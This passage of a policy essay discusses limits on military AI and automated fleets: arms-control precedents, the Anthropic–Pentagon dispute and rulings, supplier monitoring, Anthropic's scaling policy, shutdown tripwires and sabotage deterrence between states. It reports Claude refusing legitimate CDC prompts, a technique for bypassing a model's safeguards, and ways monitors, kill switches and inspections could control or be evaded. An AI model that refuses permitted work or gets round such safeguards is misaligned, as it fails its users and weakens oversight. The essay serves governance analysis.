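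As with grid operators, inspectors could check how often people refuse the AI's proposals, and armies could mix false targets into training. Both checks would show whether people in an army generally review proposals before approving them, though neither would establish what happened in a particular strike.

### What a cap on tanks could do

Arms control has a longer record of limiting the number of weapons than of limiting the authority to use them. In November 1990, the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped five kinds of military equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals.

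| Equipment | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

These caps were far easier to check than human control is. The treaty defined a tank partly by its weight and the calibre of its gun, which an inspector could measure. Governments exchanged photographs of each type of equipment and yearly lists of what they held and where. Inspectors needed to give only 36 hours' notice of a visit and could wait until they had arrived in the country to name the site. The members destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment in the first few years.

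The treaty also showed how governments get round numerical limits. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. It then reassigned three army divisions to the navy and argued that their equipment no longer counted, until the other members made it back down.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe collapsed for political reasons. It set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which stopped making sense after the Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its members later joined NATO. The treaty's members signed an updated version in 1999, but NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, ending its part in inspections and data sharing, and withdrew completely in November 2023. NATO's members suspended the treaty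 in response.

Russia's refusal to admit inspectors in 2007 was as clear a signal as any tripwire could give, but the treaty did not specify a response. The United States waited almost four years before it stopped sharing its own data with Russia. When Russia massed forces on Ukraine's border by 2022, nobody could inspect them under the treaty.

A cap on armed drones would be harder to run. At their wartime pace, Ukraine's workshops could produce 20,000 drones, equal to the CFE limit on tanks, in about four days. Armies also lose drones so quickly that the stock on the day of an inspection would be a poor guide to the stock over the next month. A numerical cap would work better for larger armed drones that need runways.

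A cap on numbers also doesn't require a person to decide when to fire. An army could keep to a limit of 10,000 armed drones and let software choose every target. A rule that a person must approve every strike has an equally serious gap, because an army could follow it and still build a million drones that one update would make autonomous. As with robots, a register should count those drones too. Altmann wants governments to exchange information about remotely controlled weapons as they did under the CFE, adding the size of each type, and to accept inspections of bases and exercises.

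### Nuclear launch

The narrowest proposed limit is that an AI system should never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement.

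The following month Congress put a similar principle into the annual US defence law. The law makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The provision sets no penalty. A stronger bill from 2023 would have cut off funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it never passed.

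In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next month. It isn't binding, and the United States and Russia both voted against it. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, so its vote shows that countries that agree on the principle may still refuse to let the UN spell it out.

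Declared agreement on human control goes further for nuclear weapons than for other weapons, since even rivals like the United States and China have stated the same principle. One reason is that the commitment brings little military disadvantage. A drone that waits for human approval may lose a fight to one that doesn't, whereas a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours after an attack. Leaders also have a personal interest in keeping the launch decision for themselves rather than giving it to a machine. Launch procedures already require people to act, so countries didn't have to dismantle any existing systems to make the commitment.

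A government's promise to keep doing what it already does is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision, but the system's designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version. No country allows foreign inspectors to examine its nuclear command software, and a sealed record of a nuclear launch would come too late to be useful.

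### Advice that shapes the decision

None of these commitments limits the use of AI to inform the person who decides. The three allies come closest, because their promise mentions actions that inform the decision, but an analyst who read an AI system's conclusion aloud to the president would count as human involvement. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president might have less than ten minutes to respond. In that time, an AI assessment that an attack is almost certainly real could determine the president's decision, even though a human would still give the order.

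Most alarms from even a very accurate warning system would be false, because real attacks are so rare. A system that assessed the evidence every minute and wrongly reported an attack once in a million assessments would still give a false alarm about every two years.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that systems that advise commanders can influence lethal decisions without carrying them out, and so fall outside strict definitions of autonomous weapons. Their own test would cover any military system that relies on machine learning and contributes to decisions or advice on using lethal force. This would include target lists and nuclear warning systems as well as drones. It would also include much routine intelligence software, so a regulator would have to decide which advice mattered most.

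People have overruled false warnings of nuclear attack because they had other evidence. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to involve only five missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. In November 1979, a training scenario got into live American warning computers, which displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. If an AI system merged those readings into a single probability, officers could make the same check only if they could still see each sensor's data separately.

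## Limits that AI companies put in military contracts

A company that sells AI to an army can set its own limits on weapons use without waiting for a treaty. For example, it might forbid the army to let the model choose targets, and end the contract if the army breaks that rule. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute after the Pentagon rejected such a limit.

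### What a supplier can see and stop

An AI company has five main ways to limit how a military uses its model. All of them are weaker on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet and closed to anyone without security clearance.

| Method | What it can detect or stop | What it misses on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| A contract clause forbidding certain uses | Breaches that the army admits or somebody leaks | Nearly everything else, if the supplier can't see the prompts |
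| Training the model to refuse | Requests that look forbidden | A forbidden task split into harmless-looking steps or presented as an exercise |
| Control over where the model runs | Use on board a drone, if the model stays in a data centre | Target lists and orders that the data centre sends out |
| A right to audit | Patterns of forbidden use, after the event | Logs that no outsider has clearance to read |
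| Withdrawal | Further use, or at least access to newer models | Copies that the army already holds and keeps running |

Anthropic relied mainly on the contract clause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the company's limited control over Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked the model. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It could only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

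If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak. A model's refusals work even when the supplier can't see how the model is being used, but they also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. A commander would reasonably worry about a similar mistake in battle.

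### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

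Anthropic refused two days later. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

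DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing more about whether a supplier could hold the Pentagon to those limits than about what it planned to do.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. Hegseth signed the formal supply chain risk designation on 3 March.

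Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the memo justifying the designation. In it, he argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations and might disable or alter Claude during a war. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. If so, the objection is strong, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's permission. Anthropic replied that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that it had never sought a part in operational decisions. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

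### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws that had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with military supplies during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

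On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system. She held that it was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism, and that punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

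On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law's definition of risk covers manipulation by "any person". The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion.

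The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing speech, since it had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and raised the supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. The appeals majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the final refusal, since Anthropic had campaigned for such limits since its founding and still won a large contract. The two causes are hard to separate because, in his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the contract term and publicly criticised the Pentagon's demand.

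On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

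### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims to have the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. It also published some of the contract's wording, which restricts weapons less than Anthropic's terms do but comes with more means of enforcement.

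Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows its AI to be used for "all lawful purposes" and bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since US policy calls for "appropriate" human judgement and bans no type of autonomous weapon, the clause may forbid very little. The Pentagon also writes the Department policy, so it could relax the limit without asking OpenAI.

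OpenAI says its military contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes to them couldn't alter its limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this reading appears to be wrong under American contract law. The published wording supports their doubts, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing but not in the sentence about human control.

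The surveillance terms are stricter. On 2 March OpenAI announced new contract wording that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which was one of Amodei's main concerns. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The new wording covers only intentional surveillance, so a search aimed at foreigners that also collected data on Americans might not violate it.

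OpenAI has more ways to discover a breach than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, where it operates and updates its own classifiers, programs that check how people are using a model. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance will work alongside the military, although the published terms don't explicitly let them block anything. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

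These checks can enforce only the limits in the contract. If Pentagon policy allowed an autonomous weapon, a classifier might detect that OpenAI's model was directing it, but that use wouldn't breach the contract. OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they would have to run on the weapon itself. That requirement is an obstacle for a drone that has to work when its radio link is jammed. But a drone with a working link could take orders from a model in a data centre, and general models can already direct robots through simpler onboard controllers.

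### A safeguard that the buyer sees as a threat

A supplier that can stop its model can prevent an army from misusing it, but the same ability could let a private company weaken the army in the middle of a war. The appeals court in effect accepted that a supplier's influence over its model can be a security risk, even though Anthropic could not switch off the copies the Pentagon already had. By then the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly train future models to follow the company's own moral judgements.

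That fear is hard to disprove because the Pentagon tests each model before using it, but no test can cover every situation in a war. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a broader case for the government, arguing that an army can't plan properly if the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

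But the black-box argument applies to every AI supplier, as the government conceded in California. It applies at least as strongly to OpenAI, which runs its model for the Pentagon and can change the classifiers around it. The Pentagon allowed a company that agreed to "all lawful purposes" more technical control than the company that refused had. It therefore seems to have been concerned mainly with who sets the limits, rather than who could interfere with the software.

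A contract could keep some of the safeguard while reducing the threat. The supplier could list in advance what its model will refuse, so that the army could plan around the refusals or buy something else. It could also give up any power to switch off a model in use, and keep only the right to withhold the next version after a notice period, for example 90 days. Each change would make a sudden failure in battle less likely, though hidden behaviour would still be possible.

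The contract could also assign monitoring to someone other than the supplier or the commander. Claude Gov already recorded risk scores that Anthropic wasn't allowed to see. An inspector general with security clearance could read such scores and investigate when high-risk prompts about weapons exceeded an agreed level. That would put a tripwire inside the classified network without giving a company any say over operations. But an inspector general works for the same government as the commander, and a president who wanted no oversight could replace an inspector who objected.

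### When the buyer can change supplier

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's agreement three days later showed that he could quickly find another supplier. One company's limit doesn't stop an army from doing something if another company will help.

Suppose an army could buy from five companies, each with an 80 per cent chance of refusing to supply AI for autonomous weapons (the figures are invented). If the companies decided independently, the chance that all five would refuse would be only 33 per cent. They could agree on a common limit, but a joint refusal to sell might break competition law. Even a common limit wouldn't stop an army from running a model whose weights anyone can download, because no supplier can withdraw it.

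Companies also watch what happens to one another. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of its Pentagon agreement. A company willing to lose one contract over a principle might not be willing to lose many of its other customers. The trade group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), objects that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and makes contractors' position less certain. The government can also pressure a supplier in other ways. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

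A company's limit can still delay the uses it forbids, especially if the company's model is much better than its rivals'. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove it. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The delay shrinks as other companies catch up, and a military that expects a dispute can prepare by buying from several suppliers at once.

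A law could close the gap by forbidding the use, whichever company supplied the model. Until one exists, Congress could treat a dispute like this as a warning. It could require the Pentagon to report whenever it asks a supplier to remove a limit on weapons or surveillance, and to wait 30 days before signing a contract without that limit. In the Anthropic case, this rule would have required a report in autumn 2025, several months before Hegseth's ultimatum.

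## From alarm to action

Even if Congress made the Pentagon report every request to drop a limit, the report would change nothing until somebody acted on it.

The table shows who could take each step of a response in the United States today if a tripwire went off for a fleet of civilian robots. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | Who has the power now | Likely time | What can stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
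| Report | No general duty to report robots, though companies must report serious driverless-car crashes | Five days for a serious crash, no deadline for most robots | Late or misleading reports |
| Check | Separate agencies for cars, drones, workplaces and consumer goods | Weeks to months | Secrecy, a shortage of experts, a locked gate |
| Decide | The agency that licenses the machine, a court, or the president in some emergencies | Hours to years | Disputed evidence, lawsuits, politics |
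| Apply | Usually the company that makes or runs the machines | Hours for software in a data centre, weeks or more for machines on customers' premises | Refusal, or machines the company can't reach |
| Take effect | Inspectors would have to confirm it | Days to months | Half-built robots, hidden stocks |

The decision to act is the weakest step. No US official has general power to halt a fleet when it grows too large or when one AI system controls too much of it. Even when workers are in imminent danger, federal safety inspectors need a court order to close a site. In the EU, national authorities can order a product off the market if it poses a serious risk, but a million robots that each work perfectly might not count as a dangerous product.

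### Twenty-two days to stop Cruise's cars

An agency with clear authority can act quickly. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country, and in early November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

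Cruise needed the department's permission to operate, so the department could act without proving a crime or waiting for a new law. Checking what had happened took longer. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and received the footage only on 13 October, while Cruise said it had shown officials the full video from the start.

The suspension also disrupted the public very little. Cruise ran a few hundred cars, and its passengers could take a taxi or a bus instead. Officials would find it much harder to issue the same order if driverless vehicles carried a city's food.

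### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The US government moved even faster against two AI models, although it had no law written for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all users to ensure compliance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

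The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers a 2018 export control law the most likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never on anything like this scale.

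Anthropic believed the alarm was about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If Anthropic is right, much of the checking came after the decision. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a false alarm.

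The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again but left the limits on Fable in place, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. A company source told Reuters that Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique, and that the flaws the technique exposed had been known and patched earlier (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

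The withdrawal took effect within a day because customers used both models over the internet and Anthropic was willing to cut them off. A model already installed on a million robots would keep working. Export law is also an awkward tool for physical tripwires, since it controls who gets a technology and not how much of it they run. It might not cover a robot fleet that an American company operated in the United States with American staff. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

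### Anthropic's dropped pause and declared threshold

A company can commit to stopping its own work without a court order. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards as AI capabilities rose, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards.

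On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the pause. Semafor described the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could not achieve some of the planned safeguards alone.

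Williams and Freund describe a further problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. The old policy also had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Still, on balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

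In November Anthropic declared that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is reached when AI helps compress two years of normal progress into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company came to declare this. In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. On 9 November the company said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

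The declaration led to more monitoring and research, but no pause. The policy calls for ambitious security projects, systematic tests of whether models behave as intended, tougher attacks on the company's own safeguards, and a record of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour. FutureSearch gives target dates of 1 January 2027 for the monitoring and 15 January for a framework on the pace of AI development. Two days after the declaration, Zinner had found no separate public announcement of it, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already concluded from the company's October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

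METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. If the models had crossed it by then, the declaration came almost four months late, and monitoring would start five and a half months after the crossing. At twice the normal pace, AI would have made eleven months of progress in that time.

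Outsiders have little chance of settling the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic can also change the goals it has set itself. In May it removed one on data retention from its public roadmap, explaining there that a larger project had made a separate goal unnecessary.

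A robot manufacturer that enforced its own limit would face the same temptations. It would be safer for an outside body to take the measurement and declare any breach, and for the manufacturer to have no say in either.

### The red line in Syria

Governments also hesitate to act when their own red lines are crossed. On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama said that Syria would cross a red line if it began moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, and that this would change his calculus. He did not specify how many weapons would count or how the United States would respond.

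By June 2013 the US government had concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and it promised more help to the opposition. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, near Damascus. Estimates of the dead ranged from several hundred to the US figure of more than 1,400. UN inspectors were already in Damascus but needed five days to reach the site and three more weeks to publish their findings. The United States released its own assessment nine days after the attack.

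Obama said he had the authority to order strikes, but on 31 August he chose to ask Congress first. Two days earlier, the British parliament had voted against taking part. Neither house of Congress had voted by the time Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The United States and Russia agreed on terms on 14 September, and the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014.

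The agreement removed far more chemicals than air strikes could safely have destroyed, though critics often treat this episode as the standard example of an empty threat. Fear of strikes probably helped bring the agreement about. But it covered only what Syria declared, and inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. Syrian forces used chlorine in later attacks and sarin again in April 2017. Within three days, President Trump ordered a missile strike on an air base without asking Congress, and another chemical attack followed a year later. In 2025, after the government fell, international inspectors still had more than 100 suspected sites to check.

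Any robots left undeclared would be an even bigger problem if their number could grow. Suppose a country hid 5 per cent of its robots, along with the factories to make more, and destroyed the rest. If the hidden stock doubled every six months, the country would have as many robots as before in about 26 months.

### Stopping, recalling, blocking and unplugging

A government that decided to act against a robot fleet could take four main physical measures, which differ in how much they leave running.

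| Measure | How soon it works | What keeps running | Main cost once people depend on robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping production | Weeks, as factories finish half-built machines | Every existing robot | Nobody replaces robots that break |
| Blocking updates | Hours, if suppliers cooperate | Every robot, on its current software | Known security flaws stay open |
| Recalling robots | Hours to stop them remotely, weeks to collect them | Robots that ignore or never receive the order | The work they did stops |
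| Cutting power | At once for data centres and chargers, hours for robots on batteries | Sites with their own generators | Homes and hospitals on the same lines may lose supply |

Blocking updates is the obvious first step, because it prevents a sudden transfer of control and is easy to reverse. It does not help if the robots already have a harmful update. A regulator could prepare to block updates by requiring every update to a large fleet to be signed with two digital keys, one held by the supplier and one by an independent body. The regulator could then stop updates by telling that body not to sign, even if the supplier refused to help. But the second key would be a target for hackers, and slow signing would delay urgent repairs.

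The other measures become more disruptive as robots take over more of the work. At first, when a robot is stopped, its owner loses some output and a person can fill in. Later, the people who did the job have retired or moved on, and those who remain are out of practice. Eventually owners redesign the workplace with narrow aisles, no lighting and controls that only machines can use. By then robots may be repairing the power lines that charge them and delivering each other's spare parts, so halting one fleet would soon stop others.

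A threat to shut robots down would therefore weaken over time, just as Plan A's threat to destroy them would. As an invented example, suppose a shutdown costs a country $1 billion a day when robots do a tenth of the work in its food supply, and $50 billion a day when they do nearly all of it. An official who would order a week's halt on weak evidence in the first case might want near-certainty in the second. The same trigger would then lead to a slower response, because officials would take longer to decide.

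### Reserves and drills

People can replace a missing workforce at short notice if they already know the job. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who hadn't joined the strike kept at least half of flights going. Rebuilding the full workforce took most of a decade.

A reserve of human labour for robot-run services could be much smaller than the old workforce, because it would only have to keep people alive and safe. Suppose a region's food distribution once employed 100,000 people and now employs 10,000, with robots doing the rest. If moving 30 per cent of the usual goods would prevent hunger, doing so without robots would take about 30,000 people, 20,000 more than it now employs. Training those reservists for ten days a year would take about as much working time as 900 full-time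 jobs. Maintaining enough lorries, forklifts and warehouses that people can operate might cost more than the training.

Stocks of food, medicine and spare parts would have to last until the reserve was ready. If reservists needed ten days to get deliveries moving and shops and homes held four days of food, the region would need at least six more days' supply.

Drills would show whether any of this worked. As with manual fallback on power grids, a regulator could start with a small part of the system, perhaps by ordering a random 5 per cent of a fleet to stop for a day. If 10,000 robots were ordered to stop and 300 kept working, inspectors could find out why. The drills should also include the officials who would decide whether to order a real shutdown, and some should start late on a Friday, when the person with the authority to sign may be hard to reach.

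A company might prefer to run its drills when demand is low and every robot is near its base. The regulator should therefore choose the day, except in places such as hospitals where a surprise stop could hurt somebody.

### Automatic or discretionary

A tripwire can save time by triggering the measure automatically. US stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day before the last part of the session. This happened four times in March 2020. No one has to judge whether the fall is serious, and traders know when trading will resume.

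Automatic rules are harder to keep when the response they require lasts longer. A 1994 US law required sanctions on any country, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that set off a nuclear device. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. By July Congress had exempted credit for farm exports, partly because American growers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan. The US had lifted most of the other sanctions by the end of 2001, while both countries kept their weapons.

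The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined the two approaches. Any of the main parties could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block them with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China couldn't stall the decision, but they weakened enforcement by refusing to recognise the sanctions.

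A similar rule for robots could freeze a fleet's size and software as soon as the fleet reached the trigger level. The freeze would continue unless a named official ended it, and the official would have to publish the reasons. Recalls and power cuts would still need a separate decision, since a mistaken recall or power cut could kill people.

Even a mild automatic measure can be expensive. Suppose a freeze costs $50 million a day, checking takes ten days, and nine alarms in ten are false. Each alarm would cost $500 million, or $5 billion for every real one. That may be acceptable if the freeze has a good chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster, but it would not be worthwhile for a tripwire that guards against $2 billion in damage.

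An automatic trigger also invites manipulation. A company could hold its count just below the threshold, and a hacker could fake a surge in a competitor's count to freeze its fleet. Requiring two independent measurements, such as supplier records and an inspector's sample, would make a faked alarm less likely, though it would add days to the response. If the trigger is instead left to discretion, whoever would lose from the response has a reason to decide that nothing has happened, a weakness Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy.

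### Destroying each other's computing power

Plan A's threat to destroy computing power would apply to whatever the United States and China had built since their deal began. One version of the scenario puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would advance on the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips before those forces could seize them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Another option is a kill switch that the rival controls.

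The mutual destruction is meant to return both countries to roughly where they started. Otherwise the deal could make a later race worse, because the world would have kept accumulating chips while it lasted. Kokotajlo thinks there might be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, presses this objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, where the "dry tinder" is the stock of chips. He also questions whether the mutual destruction would work.

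Suppose computing power has grown a hundredfold since the deal, and the two sides then destroy 90 per cent of what they have added. They would still have almost eleven times as much as at the start. To get back to twice the starting level, they would have to destroy about 99 per cent of the additions. A government preparing to cheat would only need to save a small share of its chips, and the side that expected the deal to break would have more time to hide them.

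Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, accepts much of the worry, arguing that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret AI projects are a serious danger and both monitoring and destruction are reliable. Plan A defends building them anyway on the grounds that a long freeze could also collapse, and that research with more capable AI might by then have made a new race less dangerous. That defence is reasonable if the deal lasts for many years, but much weaker if the deal breaks down early, after the chips have accumulated and before the safety research has produced results.

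Plan A would destroy robots too, but many would be scattered among homes, farms and hospitals, where neither country could destroy them as cleanly as it could a data centre in Mongolia. Any that survived could keep working with models stored on board.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect countries to deter each other, even without a deal, from building AI that would let one country dominate the rest or that it might lose control of. If a country seemed close to building such AI, its rivals would sabotage the project to protect themselves. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists.

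*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of steps a country could take against a rival's AI project. The lowest is spying, followed by secret sabotage of a model's training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical attacks on the sites and, at the top, wider hostilities. The paper argues that burying data centres would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike in the meantime. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, it proposes that countries explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, accept inspections and perhaps install off switches that several countries control together.

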